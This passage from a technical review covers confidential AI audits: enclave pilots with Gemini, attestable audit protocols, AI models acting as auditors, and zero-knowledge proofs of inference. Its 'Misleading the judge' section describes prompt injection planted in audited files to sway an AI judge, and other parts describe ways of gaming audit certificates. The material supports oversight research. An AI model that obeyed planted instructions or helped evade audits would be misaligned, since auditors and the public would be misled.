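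Participants complained that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted without displaying the certificates. That is a reasonable request, although users would then rely on the icon's designer to do the checking.

In the trial, two organisations agreed on a computation and ran it in a GPU enclave while GPU enclaves were still in public beta. The trial couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with anything valuable. OpenMined itself says the trial missed the central milestone, which was for two organisations to protect their actual confidential assets this way.

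### The 2026 test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had piloted double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with two auditors. The auditors were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched in January. OpenMined supplied the software, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions.

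The announcement's claim to be first applies only to proprietary models of the "frontier class". Trask and colleagues acknowledge in the joint technical report that MLCommons had already used the same kind of Google enclave to test encrypted medical imaging models. "Frontier class" is also a generous description of Flash-Lite, which was more than a year old by the time of the test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Google made it generally available in July 2025 and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family.

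The model ran in Google's own cloud on a single machine of a size that customers can rent, with an Intel processor in TDX mode and one H100 GPU. The weights entered the enclave when it started, and Google's usual software for serving Gemini ran inside it. Other programs in the enclave reached the model through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using a network.

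AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model responds to hazardous prompts in ways it shouldn't. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve to replace those in use, and AVERI drew on prompts that no model had ever processed. These covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote them worked under strict non-disclosure terms. Even within the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards, which included people from AVERI, few members had seen the prompts.

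AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff grade them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, which MINT Research describes as qualitative with some small-scale quantitative results. AVERI took no payment for the work.

This arrangement was simpler than the general procedure. The grading took place outside the enclave, so AVERI did not have to submit secret grading code for checking. Google also let AVERI read complete answers, including those about weapons, where a more cautious developer might have released only totals. Google risked little by doing this, because anyone could already question Flash-Lite through Google's API and read its answers. With an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards, the answers might be sensitive, and the two sides would have more to negotiate.

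After AVERI's test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts the institute used, in which languages, who graded the answers or what Google learned from them. The test is mainly useful as evidence that a government body with its own questions was willing to use a system that a nonprofit had just tried.

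### What the Gemini test left open

Nobody published a safety score for Gemini from either test. The technical report describes how to run such a test but does not show how safe Gemini is. It also omits the number of AILuminate prompts, the time the work took, and any measurement of how much the enclave slowed the model. It identifies the benchmark as version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

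The pilot also can't show whether secrecy changed the result. No model had processed the reserve prompts before, so Google had presumably had no chance to train on them. If AVERI had sent them through the ordinary API, the first score would probably have been just as free of contamination, unless Google had recognised the prompts as they arrived and treated them specially. The enclave's main benefit is that AVERI and MLCommons can reuse the prompts on Google's next model. To measure that benefit, someone would have to compare prompts kept in enclaves with similar ones sent through APIs, over several generations of models.

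Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection: AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code, outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports. In 2024, by contrast, companies that were not parties to the test checked those reports. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The auditors had good technical reasons to believe this, but they relied on Google for part of the proof.

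Flash-Lite also fitted on one GPU, which avoided having to protect traffic between several. If the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory held all of the model's weights at two bytes each, Flash-Lite has fewer than 40 billion weights, while the largest models have over a trillion. Trask and colleagues plan to move to larger clusters and to work on ways to hide the model's architecture from the auditor.

The pilot did test whether organisations would take part when they had something to lose, which Trask and colleagues regard as the measure of success. The evidence is fairly strong for the auditors. A leak would have spoiled prompts that MLCommons had paid to produce and had never used, and the Singapore institute took a similar risk with its own. Google risked less, because the model was one of its smallest and the weights never left its own cloud, so it didn't have to trust another company's data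 centre. Its consent would be stronger evidence if the enclave had been on someone else's machines, as it was in 2024, or if the model had been Google's best.

The participants also knew one another unusually well. OpenMined's acknowledgements thank both Brundage, who runs AVERI, and Isaac, who announced the pilot for Google, for helping to guide PySyft over the years. Andrew Trask, the technical report's first author, lists both Google and OpenMined as his affiliations. These ties don't weaken the encryption, but they probably made the legal and practical arrangements easier. An auditor without such ties to Google might find that these arrangements take much longer.

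As in 2024, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger burden than the extra computing. They don't say how long either took, so it is hard to judge whether the burden fell between the two trials. They hope that standard procedures will eventually reduce it to almost nothing. The seven steps are the same each time, so they could serve as a standard procedure, but lawyers would still have to settle what an auditor may ask and who may see the answers. A second audit under the same agreement ought to take much less work than the first. The Singapore test might have shown how much less if the participants had recorded the time spent.

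### Government agreements and customer services

The United States government has begun to study the method. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to test AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on productivity. CAISI and OpenMined do not appear to have published any results yet.

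The agreement doesn't by itself give CAISI a model to test. In a presentation from the same month, NIST (2026) said that research agreements like OpenMined's give CAISI private benchmarks and proprietary data, while memoranda of understanding give it privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI had such memoranda with three frontier developers, among others. It could therefore in principle bring a developer and a benchmark owner together in an enclave, but it has announced no such test.

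In October 2026 the data company Scale, another of CAISI's research partners, published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses a newer form of the centre's name). Any questions Scale has made public could contaminate models' training data.

NIST is also trying the low-technology alternative to an enclave, a neutral intermediary. In July 2026 a different NIST division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Organisations submit unpublished data and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment. Data owners learn how the leading models perform on their tasks, and developers learn how their models compare with others. The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum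 science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). Taking part is voluntary, and both sides have to trust NIST with their assets. A developer might accept that for an image-analysis test but refuse to hand over its most valuable model.

No other developer appears to have announced a double-blind audit since Google's. The nearest development is a commercial service called Private Inference, which OpenAI said on 25 November 2026 that it was testing. The service processes customers' prompts in enclaves so that OpenAI can't read them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first users are a small group of business customers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the technique.

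A service like this could make audits easier to arrange, even though OpenAI didn't design it for them. The developer would already have its model running in an enclave, with the attestation and published code that customers need, and an auditor could send secret prompts as any other customer would. That would remove much of the engineering that the Gemini test required. The auditor would still need the developer's agreement for anything beyond ordinary use, because prompts about weapons or cyberattacks could break the terms of service or trigger the safeguards. It could also test only the model the service offered, which might not be the one it most wanted to examine.

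### What was real in each project

The projects differ most in how much of their material was real. The table leaves out the UK taskforce's partnership, whose results appear under the 2024 projects.

| Project | What was real | What was a stand-in | What it proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call | Social media recommender systems | Nothing | Outsiders can study a platform remotely without receiving its data |
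| EleutherAI and OpenMined, 2024 | A remote search of privately held documents | Mild biological agents in place of dangerous ones | An auditor can learn whether data it can't read contains a given subject |
| Anthropic and UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The GPU enclave and the approval process | GPT-2 and five rows of CAMEL-bio | Two organisations can approve and run a joint test in an enclave |
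| Google and AVERI, 2026 | A commercial model's weights and code, and unused AILuminate prompts | Nothing, though the model was small and a year old | A developer and an auditor will both commit real secrets to an enclave |
| Google and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | The same model, and the institute's private prompts | Nothing | A government auditor will accept the same arrangement |
| CAISI and OpenMined, 2026 | A research agreement | No published test | Nothing yet |

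## Can outsiders check an audit result without seeing the model or the test?

In the pilots, the attestation reports had to satisfy only the developer and the auditor. Regulators, customers and citizens who hear of a result have to trust the participants. To check it themselves, they would need a certificate that anyone can verify afterwards without access to the model or the test questions.

### How to produce a public certificate

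Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that produces one. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The protocol then has six steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation report with its public key.
2. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and uploads it.
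3. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops either side's code from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The test code outputs one aggregate result.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs a statement that ties both hashes to the result.
6. The enclave publishes the result and the signed statement in a transparency log, a public record that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed. It then shuts down.

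In simplified form, the signed statement is

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m,\ H(M),\ H(C \,\|\, D),\ R).$$

Here $k$ is the hardware vendor's signing key, $m$ is the measurement of the enclave's software, $M$ is the model, $C$ and $D$ are the test's code and data, and $R$ is the result. An outsider checks the signature and $m$ as they would for any attestation report. The paper's pseudocode leaves $R$ out of the signed data, presumably by mistake. A real system has to include it, or someone could attach a different score to a valid signature.

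A valid certificate shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. If two developers' certificates contain the same test hash, their models were given the same test. But a hash doesn't reveal whether the questions were relevant or well graded. The public relies on the regulator, which has seen the test, to judge its quality. Customers also need separate evidence that the certified model is the one they are using.

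The log makes it harder, but not impossible, to repeat an audit and publish only the best score, because whoever runs the machine can cut the enclave off before it publishes a bad result. If the log also includes the report from step 1, outsiders would see that an audit started and never finished. They wouldn't know which model it concerned, because the enclave publishes that report before it receives the model.

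Outsiders must also trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that each outsider can rely on the vendor they trust. But the model and questions would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

One hardware signature can cover many certificates. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, do this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. With four recipients, whose results have the hashes $L_A$ to $L_D$, the enclave signs only

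$$H(H(L_A, L_B),\ H(L_C, L_D)).$$

Recipient C gets $L_C$, $L_D$ and $H(L_A, L_B)$, which is enough to recompute the signed value. C learns nothing about the other results if the enclave mixes random data into each hash to prevent guessing.

### The Llama prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs, and quantised the model to save memory, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies).

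| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$3.01 | \$0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the CPU without it. It cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine, with extra cores for the host system. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from running a language model on a CPU, with or without the enclave. The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is $5.80/0.12 \approx 48$.

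The enclave generates 1.84 tokens per second, so writing 500 summaries of the median length (38 tokens) would take almost three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues therefore recommend the prototype for small, hand-written tests.

The effect of compression is harder to judge from the table, because the GPU run also used different software and settings. Counting only the MMLU answers that the scoring program could parse raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4%, so much of the gap may be due to how answers were formatted. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, a 4-bit version got 56.2% of its parseable answers right and an 8-bit version 57.5%. The 2-, 4- and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. These counts are too small to show that compression leaves safety unchanged.

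The protocol lets a developer have a compressed copy audited and then deploy the full model. An enclave makes the copy and signs a statement that links its hash to the full model's. The statement proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. If compression weakens the model, testing the copy for dangerous capabilities would understate the full model's risk.

### Faster hardware and longer chains

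Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a certificate system on an Intel TDX processor and an H100 GPU and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Schnabl and colleagues also listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation, but the Blackwell machines that Asad and Grunseid tested do support multiple GPUs.

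PAL\*M can certify fine-tuning, compression and data set statistics as well as test results. Training data often doesn't fit in the enclave's memory, so it stays on a disk that the machine's operator controls, and the training program reads it in random order. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes into a value that doesn't depend on their order. If the operator changes a record, that value no longer matches the original data set's.

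Many audits also involve more than two parties. In the Gemini test, Google supplied the model, MLCommons the questions and AVERI the graders. Earlier systems needed a custom protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers reusable steps that parties can chain together. Suppose one enclave compresses a developer's model, a second runs a benchmark owner's questions on it, and a third grades the answers with the auditor's code. If each enclave signs the hashes of what it received and what it produced, an outsider can confirm that each step's output was the next step's input, without seeing the data itself.

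Cove's developers describe three uses: a confidential benchmark, a model service that comes with proof of the model's tested capabilities, and a two-sided check of capabilities. They demonstrated the confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel TDX and published the code.

### An AI model as the auditor

A benchmark applies a fixed procedure to produce a number, but some audit questions require someone to read private material and judge, for example, whether a company's code contains the safeguards it has described. Google researchers argued in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable AI model could do this in place of a human intermediary. The model would keep no memory between tasks, and strict rules would limit what information went in and out.

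In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system for auditing private code. The auditor's AI model breaks a broad question into simple ones. A second model, the judge, is meant to run inside an enclave. The judge lists, searches and reads the company's files, then answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output.

The company sets a limit on the number of questions, say 40. Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information each, so the answers from one session can reveal no more than

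$$40 \times \log_2 4 = 80\ \text{bits}.$$

That is too little to reconstruct a codebase or even a 256-bit cryptographic key, although four sessions would be enough for the key. The limit offers little protection for secrets that fit into a single answer, such as whether a company uses a certain training method. It also does not cover response times, which can leak information and which the prototype did not hold constant.

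Before the audit, the company hashes all its files, so it can't swap one halfway through. Every request from the judge and every reply from the company then goes into a running hash:

$$H_i = H(H_{i-1} \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the request and $a_i$ the reply. Both the company and the judge's software sign this value as they go. The auditor receives a short certificate for each answer. The full record, including the judge's reasoning, is encrypted so that only the company can read it.

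Rowstron's experiments tested the judge but not the privacy protections. They simulated the enclave on an ordinary computer and used Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. That model ran on Google's servers, so Google received any code given to the judge. A small open model could run inside the enclave, but Rowstron considered such models much less capable.

### How often the judge was wrong

The test material was the public code for 21 published computer science papers. The system answered five questions for each paper. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 simple questions, with seven audits using more than 40.

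Two of the five questions were whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the published results. The system did well on these. It found that 18 codebases implemented their papers, two did so partly, and one, whose source files were empty skeletons, did not. In another case, it found no good evidence that the code had produced the results. The paper pointed readers to a different version for that purpose, so the answer was right about the files the judge saw but misleading about the research.

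As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper. All 42 answers to these two questions were correctly "no".

The other three questions were only about the code, so the wrong paper should not have affected their answers. Rowstron also gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, full access to the code and asked it to review the original answers.

| Question about the code | Answers that changed with the wrong paper, out of 21 | Original answers disputed by Gemini CLI, out of 21 |
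|---|---|---|
| Is it complete and tested? | 6 | 5 |
| Is it production or prototype quality? | 4 | 2 |
| Is the cryptography implemented correctly? | 8 | 4 |

Rowstron says less than 20% of the answers changed, apparently counting all five questions. On the three questions whose answers should have stayed the same, 18 of 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron did not repeat the audits with the correct paper, so it isn't clear how much of this was random variation. Either way, a company could pass or fail on its cryptography depending on the run.

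Some of the disputed answers were wrong. The system reported insecure home-made cryptography in a project that used a standard library, and it judged the project with the empty files to be complete. In three of the 11 disputes, Gemini CLI accepted the answer but not the reasons. Gemini CLI was not an independent check, because it used the same family of models and had access to the first verdicts. Rowstron also did not verify every answer manually.

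The one-word format may cause some of these errors. The auditor's model writes its verdict without access to the judge's reasons, so it has to fill in the details itself. Longer answers would help, but they would also leak more. To try to prevent such leaks, Duddu and He trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights to resist requests for secrets in the private data, and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary.

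The reported leakage was negligible, and the reported loss on unrelated tasks was less than six percentage points. However, Qwen3-8B both filtered the answers and judged whether any secrets had got through, so it may have missed the same leaks twice. The data's owner also had to specify the secrets in advance. A four-answer limit is cruder, but it holds even if the judge doesn't work as intended.

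### Misleading the judge

The judge reads files that the company under audit has written. The company could plant instructions in them, such as a comment telling the judge to ignore errors, an attack called prompt injection. Rowstron accepts that the judge can't avoid reading such text and relies on deterrence, because the text becomes part of the signed record. But only the company can read that record, so this deters the company only if a contract or a court can force it to hand the record over. The auditor could also ask the judge whether the files contain hidden instructions, but a judge that had already followed them might not answer correctly.

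*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design for public funding agencies that use an AI model to score proposals. Applicants write the proposals, so they could include instructions meant to influence the model. The software removes invisible text, document metadata and unusual characters before the model reads a proposal, and reports anything suspicious. The signed record contains hashes of both the original and cleaned versions, so an appeal board can check what the model was given. The cleaning step handles hidden instructions better than those written in ordinary visible prose.

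According to Bicakci, the record shows that the declared model applied the declared scoring rules to a particular document and that nobody changed the output afterwards. It doesn't show that the assessment was fair or correct. Likewise, a judge model in an audit can reach the wrong verdict even when the certificate is valid.

### Agreeing on the judge beforehand

Both sides therefore need to accept the judge and its instructions before the audit. In *Auditor in a box*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, the two sides write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, each program and prompt, the AI model to use and the permitted outputs. The enclave runs only what the plan allows. According to a related workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides.

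In the proposal's example, a user submits her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The company receives totals but no text. An auditor could use the same method to ask whether a developer had trained on certain personal data, and receive only a yes or no.

The judge is an open model, so each side can download it and test how it responds to the proposed prompts. This gives them a good basis for agreement, but it also lets a dishonest company test prompt injections on its own copy until one works. The proposal has two defences. The plan can name several models and let the enclave pick one at random, so that an attack has to work on all of them. Each side can also add a secret filter that looks for planted instructions and can report only a few bits. A closed model would make it harder to develop an attack in advance, but at least one side would have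 to accept a judge it couldn't examine.

The plan also lets a wrongly flagged company appeal by correcting the data that caused the mistake or proposing another question whose answer would clear it. The enclave evaluates the appeal under the same signed rules, and a public log records every attempt, successful or not. The proposal's claim that this can settle almost any dispute is too optimistic, because an innocent company may lack a document that proves its innocence. More importantly, appeals correct only false alarms, because a company has no reason to challenge a judge that has wrongly cleared it. To compensate, the proposal would make the judge more sensitive, which would lead to more appeals.

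A working prototype runs in a real enclave, but only as a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a real incentive to cheat has tried to break it.

Even a correct answer covers only the records the enclave received. If the judge finds no forbidden data in one training run, the company could still be using that data in another. The proposal therefore keeps a human auditor in the process. The auditor would visit the company, see enough of its systems to choose the right questions, and set up automatic checks that might release one bit a week. The auditor would also return regularly to confirm that the checks were still connected to the systems in use and to look for new questions.

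## Can cryptography replace trust in the hardware?

Anyone who extracts the signing key from an enclave's chip can forge the certificates described so far. A reader can check a zero-knowledge proof mathematically, without trusting the machine that produced it. In 2026 such proofs became practical for large language models, though they take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model. They hide only the model, so to hide the questions from the developer the parties also need secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, both of which are still very slow for models of this size.

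### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer takes its model $h$ and a secret random number $\rho$, computes a short value

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho),$$

and publishes $c$. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties it needs. The commitment is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $h$. It is binding if the developer can't feasibly find a different model that fits the same $c$.

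A plain hash of the weights is binding but not fully hiding. For example, a rival who suspects that a commercial model is an unmodified copy of an open one could hash the open model and compare the two hashes. Mixing in $\rho$ prevents this, because the rival would have to guess $\rho$ too. An auditor can commit to its questions in the same way and later show that it didn't change them after seeing the model.

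### What an audit proof establishes

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover (here the developer) convinces a verifier (the auditor, or anyone else) that a statement about secret data is true. The proof system needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a prover who doesn't hold secret data that makes the statement true can't get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability.
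- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

For an audit with test set $S$ and property $f$, the statement is

$$\text{“I know } h \text{ and } \rho \text{ such that } c=\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho) \text{ and } f(h,S)=1\text{.”}$$

The commitment $c$, the test set $S$ and the definition of $f$ are public, while $h$ and $\rho$ stay secret. If the property is an error rate of at most $t$ on $n$ questions $x$ with correct answers $y$, then

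$$f(h,S)=1 \iff \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}\big(h(x)\neq y\big)\le t,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Soundness depends on random challenges that the prover can't predict. Many systems derive these challenges by hashing the proof so far, so no live verifier is needed. The developer can then publish one proof that anyone can check.

### The developer still sees the questions

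In the protocol that Luck and colleagues use to describe existing schemes, the auditor first sends the inputs $S$ to the developer. The developer must run the model on these inputs and can't construct the proof without them.

The parties can hide the questions from everyone else by publishing a commitment to $S$ instead of $S$ itself. The questions then become part of the secret data behind the proof. But the developer is the prover and has to know all of that data, so a proof of inference that hides the model from the auditor still lets the developer read every question.

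Letting the developer see the test questions is acceptable if the auditor is willing to use each one only once. The developer first commits to a model, so that it can't build one to pass the questions after seeing them. The auditor then sends fresh questions, and the developer returns the answers with a proof that they came from the committed model. This wouldn't suit prompts that the auditor wants to reuse, such as AILuminate's.

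### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

Most proof systems for neural networks work with whole numbers modulo a prime $p$ and can directly express only addition and multiplication. The developer converts the model's weights and intermediate values into integers. It then runs the model, records every intermediate value, commits to this record and proves that each value was computed correctly from earlier ones.

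Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work of running a language model, but it is surprisingly cheap to check. Suppose a prover claims that $AB=C$ for matrices with $n$ rows and columns. Computing the product directly takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr,$$

which takes about $3n^2$. If the claim is false, it passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which also works when the verifier doesn't hold the matrices.

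Rounding is more awkward. Products of integers are large, so the model has to scale them down before the next step. To divide $z$ by 16 and round down to $y$, the prover shows that

$$z = 16y + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 16.$$

For $z=1003$, the correct values are $y=62$ and $r=11$. Without the limit on $r$, a dishonest prover could claim $y=60$ and $r=43$, and the equation would still hold. The proof therefore needs a range check for every rounded number.

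Other steps are neither sums nor products, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into proportions. The prover looks these exponentials up in a fixed table and proves that each input-output pair appears in it. Each pair of tokens that the model compares has its own score, so the number of lookups grows with the square of the text's length. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion weights reading 512 tokens. The multiplications by weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds in total.

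In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), proving one pass of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, involves about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion lookups. Solberg uses a prime $p$ of about two billion because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. But $z$ and $z+p$ are the same number in arithmetic modulo $p$, so a prover could exploit any sum that grew past $p$. To rule this out, Sable has to prove limits on the numbers at each step. Older systems used primes of around 250 bits, which leave plenty of room for large sums but make the arithmetic slower.

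### The integer model is not quite the original

Commercial models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable defines an integer version of the model and proves facts about that version.

Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B behaves differently from the original. The two versions have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. An auditor could accept a gap of that size on MMLU unless a model scored close to the pass mark.

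A developer could remove the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg wrote software to do this. With 32 simultaneous requests, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

In 2024 Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any function of the data or the model and receive the result with a proof. The system handled image classifiers and simple recommender systems, for audits such as copyright and censorship checks. Around the same time, researchers showed how to attach proofs to a model's benchmark scores, so that users could check the scores without rerunning the tests.

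Language models were harder. According to Solberg, a system called zkLLM needed up to fifteen minutes in 2024 for one inference with a model of 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, concentrated on models the size of GPT-2, and its system took about 22 seconds on a CPU. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer. It proved the feed-forward part of one layer in about 6.3 seconds, but measured complete layers only for networks much narrower than GPT-2.

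Speeds rose sharply in the second half of 2026:

| | Attestable (August) | Sable (November) | FlashProve (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token |
| Tokens per second on one GPU | 53–77 | 41–65 | About 110 |
| Size of a proof | 4–8 MiB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 0.2–0.6 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
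| Hides the weights | Yes, according to the company | No | Yes |
| Public code | None by mid-August | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference that Anthropic's staff built with academic cryptographers. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and then covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours.

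FlashProve's default proof covers less than these figures might suggest. Solberg points out that it verifies only one token, the most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but checks them against a looser criterion. A multiple-choice audit needs only one token per question, so the default would suit it well. Sable's proof is stronger for long written answers because it covers every token, the random choices made in sampling and the point at which the model stopped.

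Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The system is therefore meant for open models until it has a further layer that hides the weights.

The third system is commercial. Its developer, Attestable, announced \$20 million in funding on 11 August and said it had solved a problem that people considered impossible. The company's technical post, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes at length, is more modest and describes the benchmarks as alpha results. The system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can handle. It converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers but proves the non-linear steps in floating point. The company didn't name its proof system, and it didn't publish the parameters that determine the system's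 soundness or the amount of memory the prover needs.

Attestable's reported speeds are believable. Sable's public code reaches 41 tokens per second on one text of 16,384 tokens and 65 on a batch of four shorter texts. Attestable reports 53 and 77 for nearly the same workloads, using a model of similar size on a different GPU. It also claims much smaller proofs than Sable's, but nobody outside the company could check this from the August post.

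The auditor must also trust the software that checks the proof. FlashProve states its main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean. This verifier agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

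### Checking a random sample

In *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, Song (2026) objects that these proofs cover an integer version of the model rather than the one customers use. Song's system leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The developer commits to a record of the actual run, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within normal rounding error.

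If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. A dishonest developer can try again with a new commitment whenever the checks catch it. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants an overall chance of success below $2^{-40}$, which requires

$$2^{64}(1-\sigma)^k \le 2^{-40}.$$

For $\sigma=\tfrac12$, this gives $k \ge 104$. Song uses 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in total. Catching errors in a tenth of the computation would take 2,073.

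With the default of one half, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be good enough for customers who suspect that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, since a swap affects nearly the whole computation. An auditor counting rare dangerous answers would need a much stricter setting, because changing a few tokens could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof with 153 checks on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

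### Multi-party computation: splitting the numbers

In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the auditor run the model together, and neither sees the other's data. One common method splits every secret number into two random-looking shares. Say the developer has a weight matrix $W$, and the auditor has a vector $x$ that represents part of a question. They split them as

$$W=W_1+W_2, \qquad x=x_1+x_2 \pmod p.$$

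The developer holds $W_1$ and $x_1$, and the auditor holds $W_2$ and $x_2$. A single share is uniformly random, so it reveals nothing about the number it came from.

Each party can add shares on its own, but the product $Wx$ contains terms such as $W_1x_2$, whose factors belong to different parties. To deal with these, the two prepare shares of a random matrix $A$, a random vector $b$ and their product $C=Ab$ in advance. They can get these from a dealer they both trust, or generate them with a slower protocol. Then they reveal the differences $E=W-A$ and $d=x-b$ to each other. This is safe because $A$ and $b$ are random and neither party knows them. The product is now

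$$Wx=(A+E)(b+d)=C+Eb+Ad+Ed.$$

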